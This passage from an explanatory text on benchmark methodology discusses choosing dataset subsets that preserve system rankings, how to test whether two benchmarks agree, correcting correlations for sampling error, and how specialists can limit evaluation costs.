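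| Field | Datasets | Systems | Needed on average | Needed for the cautious target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time series classification | 112 | 35 | 5 | 11 |
| Text embeddings | 57 | 31 | 5.5 | 12 |
| Recommender systems | 30 | 9 | 15 | More than 20 |

Five time series datasets chosen with the best method reached a ρ of 0.95. But random selection did almost as well, with an average ρ of 0.92 over subsets of 2 to 20 time series datasets, compared with 0.95 for farthest-first selection. For recommender systems, no method had a higher average ρ than random selection.

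The careful methods work only if the dataset properties they measure reflect how systems rank. Gusev and Zaytsev confirmed this on artificial data, where farthest-first selection lost most of its advantage once unrelated noise dominated the dataset descriptions. For summarization, reference style and content position are therefore better properties to use than the number of documents alone.

A subset that preserves the overall ranking well can still misplace the best system. On the text embedding tasks, farthest-first selection had a higher average ρ than random selection. But its mean reciprocal rank, which measures how near the top the best model ranks on a subset, averaged 0.44, compared with 0.64 for random selection. Mean reciprocal rank is the better measure of a subset for someone who only needs to find the best system.

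Test items selected by past results may also rank new systems unreliably. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tested a method that picked the tasks whose results best matched earlier rankings. Its ρ reached 0.99 on one benchmark but fell as low as 0.48 on another when the group of agents changed. Evaluators should therefore periodically check a subset that worked for last year's systems against the full set.

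A subset that reproduces the full ranking perfectly may still be invalid for a new use, because it has the same gaps as the full collection. The text in the *STRABLE* tables is mostly short, with a median of 17 characters per cell. The ranking on the third of tables with the fewest words per cell barely agreed with the ranking on the third with the most (τ = 0.09). On the five tables consisting mainly of free text, large language models entered the top ten as text encoders. A company with long written records would therefore learn little from a subset chosen to match the overall ranking.

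### Testing whether two benchmarks agree

Developers often support a new benchmark by showing that it ranks systems similarly to an established one. *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) is a guide to this practice for language models. A high correlation between the two rankings is easy to misread, so a sound test needs precautions.

The systems should resemble those that users will choose between, because mixing very strong and very weak ones raises the correlation. There should also be enough systems to estimate the correlation precisely. With nine systems, an observed ρ of 0.90 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.98, while with 35 the interval is about 0.81 to 0.95.

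The two benchmarks being compared must not share datasets. If a benchmark averages k datasets whose scores are uncorrelated and have equal variance, each dataset still has a correlation of 1/√k with the average because it is part of that average. For two datasets, the correlation is 0.71. Dehghani and colleagues compared individual image tasks with the full 19-task score that included them, and found an average τ of about 0.60. Leaving each task out of the total before comparing would have given a fairer and probably lower figure.

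Researchers also need to know how well each benchmark would agree with a fresh version of itself. One way is to divide its inputs at random into two halves and correlate the systems' scores on them. If the halves have a correlation of h, a full-size fresh version would have one of about 2h/(1 + h), so an h of 0.67 implies 0.80. With r₁ and r₂ as these values for the two benchmarks, and r as the observed correlation between them, the correlation without sampling error would be approximately

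r / √(r₁ × r₂)

If r₁ and r₂ are both 0.80 and r is 0.72, the corrected value is 0.90, so most of the apparent disagreement is noise. If r₁ and r₂ were both 0.98 with the same r, the corrected value would be only 0.73, and the benchmarks would really rank systems differently. The formula applies to correlations between scores and is only a rough guide for rank correlations.

A report comparing benchmarks should list the pairs of systems whose order reverses between them by more than chance can explain. Two benchmarks with a Kendall's τ of 0.9 may still rank the two systems a company is considering in opposite orders. If both benchmarks contain the same annotation errors or use the same unsuitable metric, they can also produce nearly the same wrong ranking.

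### Cost and specialist needs

One objection to this procedure is that broad testing costs too much and gives specialists too little useful information. Dehghani and colleagues acknowledge that university researchers find thorough evaluation especially hard to afford, and suggest that conferences provide computing power and expertise. A hospital, for its part, may not need to know how well a system summarizes hotel reviews.

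Evaluating systems on a sample of each test set takes much less work than using the whole set. If the difference between two systems' scores has a standard deviation of 10 points across inputs, about 400 inputs, or 7% of the Multi-News test set, give a 95% confidence interval of about ±1 point. When the number of inputs is limited, it is usually better to use a few hundred from each of several datasets than thousands from one, because more inputs from the same dataset can't show how the ranking changes on other datasets.

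The specialist is right about averages, but reporting results separately for each dataset largely resolves the complaint. The hospital can ignore the hotel reviews and look at the datasets closest to its own records. It can then have clinicians compare how the three or four systems in the top tier summarize a few hundred of its own documents. If it already has a short list of systems and enough documents to test them on, it can skip the broad comparison. Researchers who claim that a system is better at summarization in general still need that comparison, because their claim covers material that no single user's test would include.
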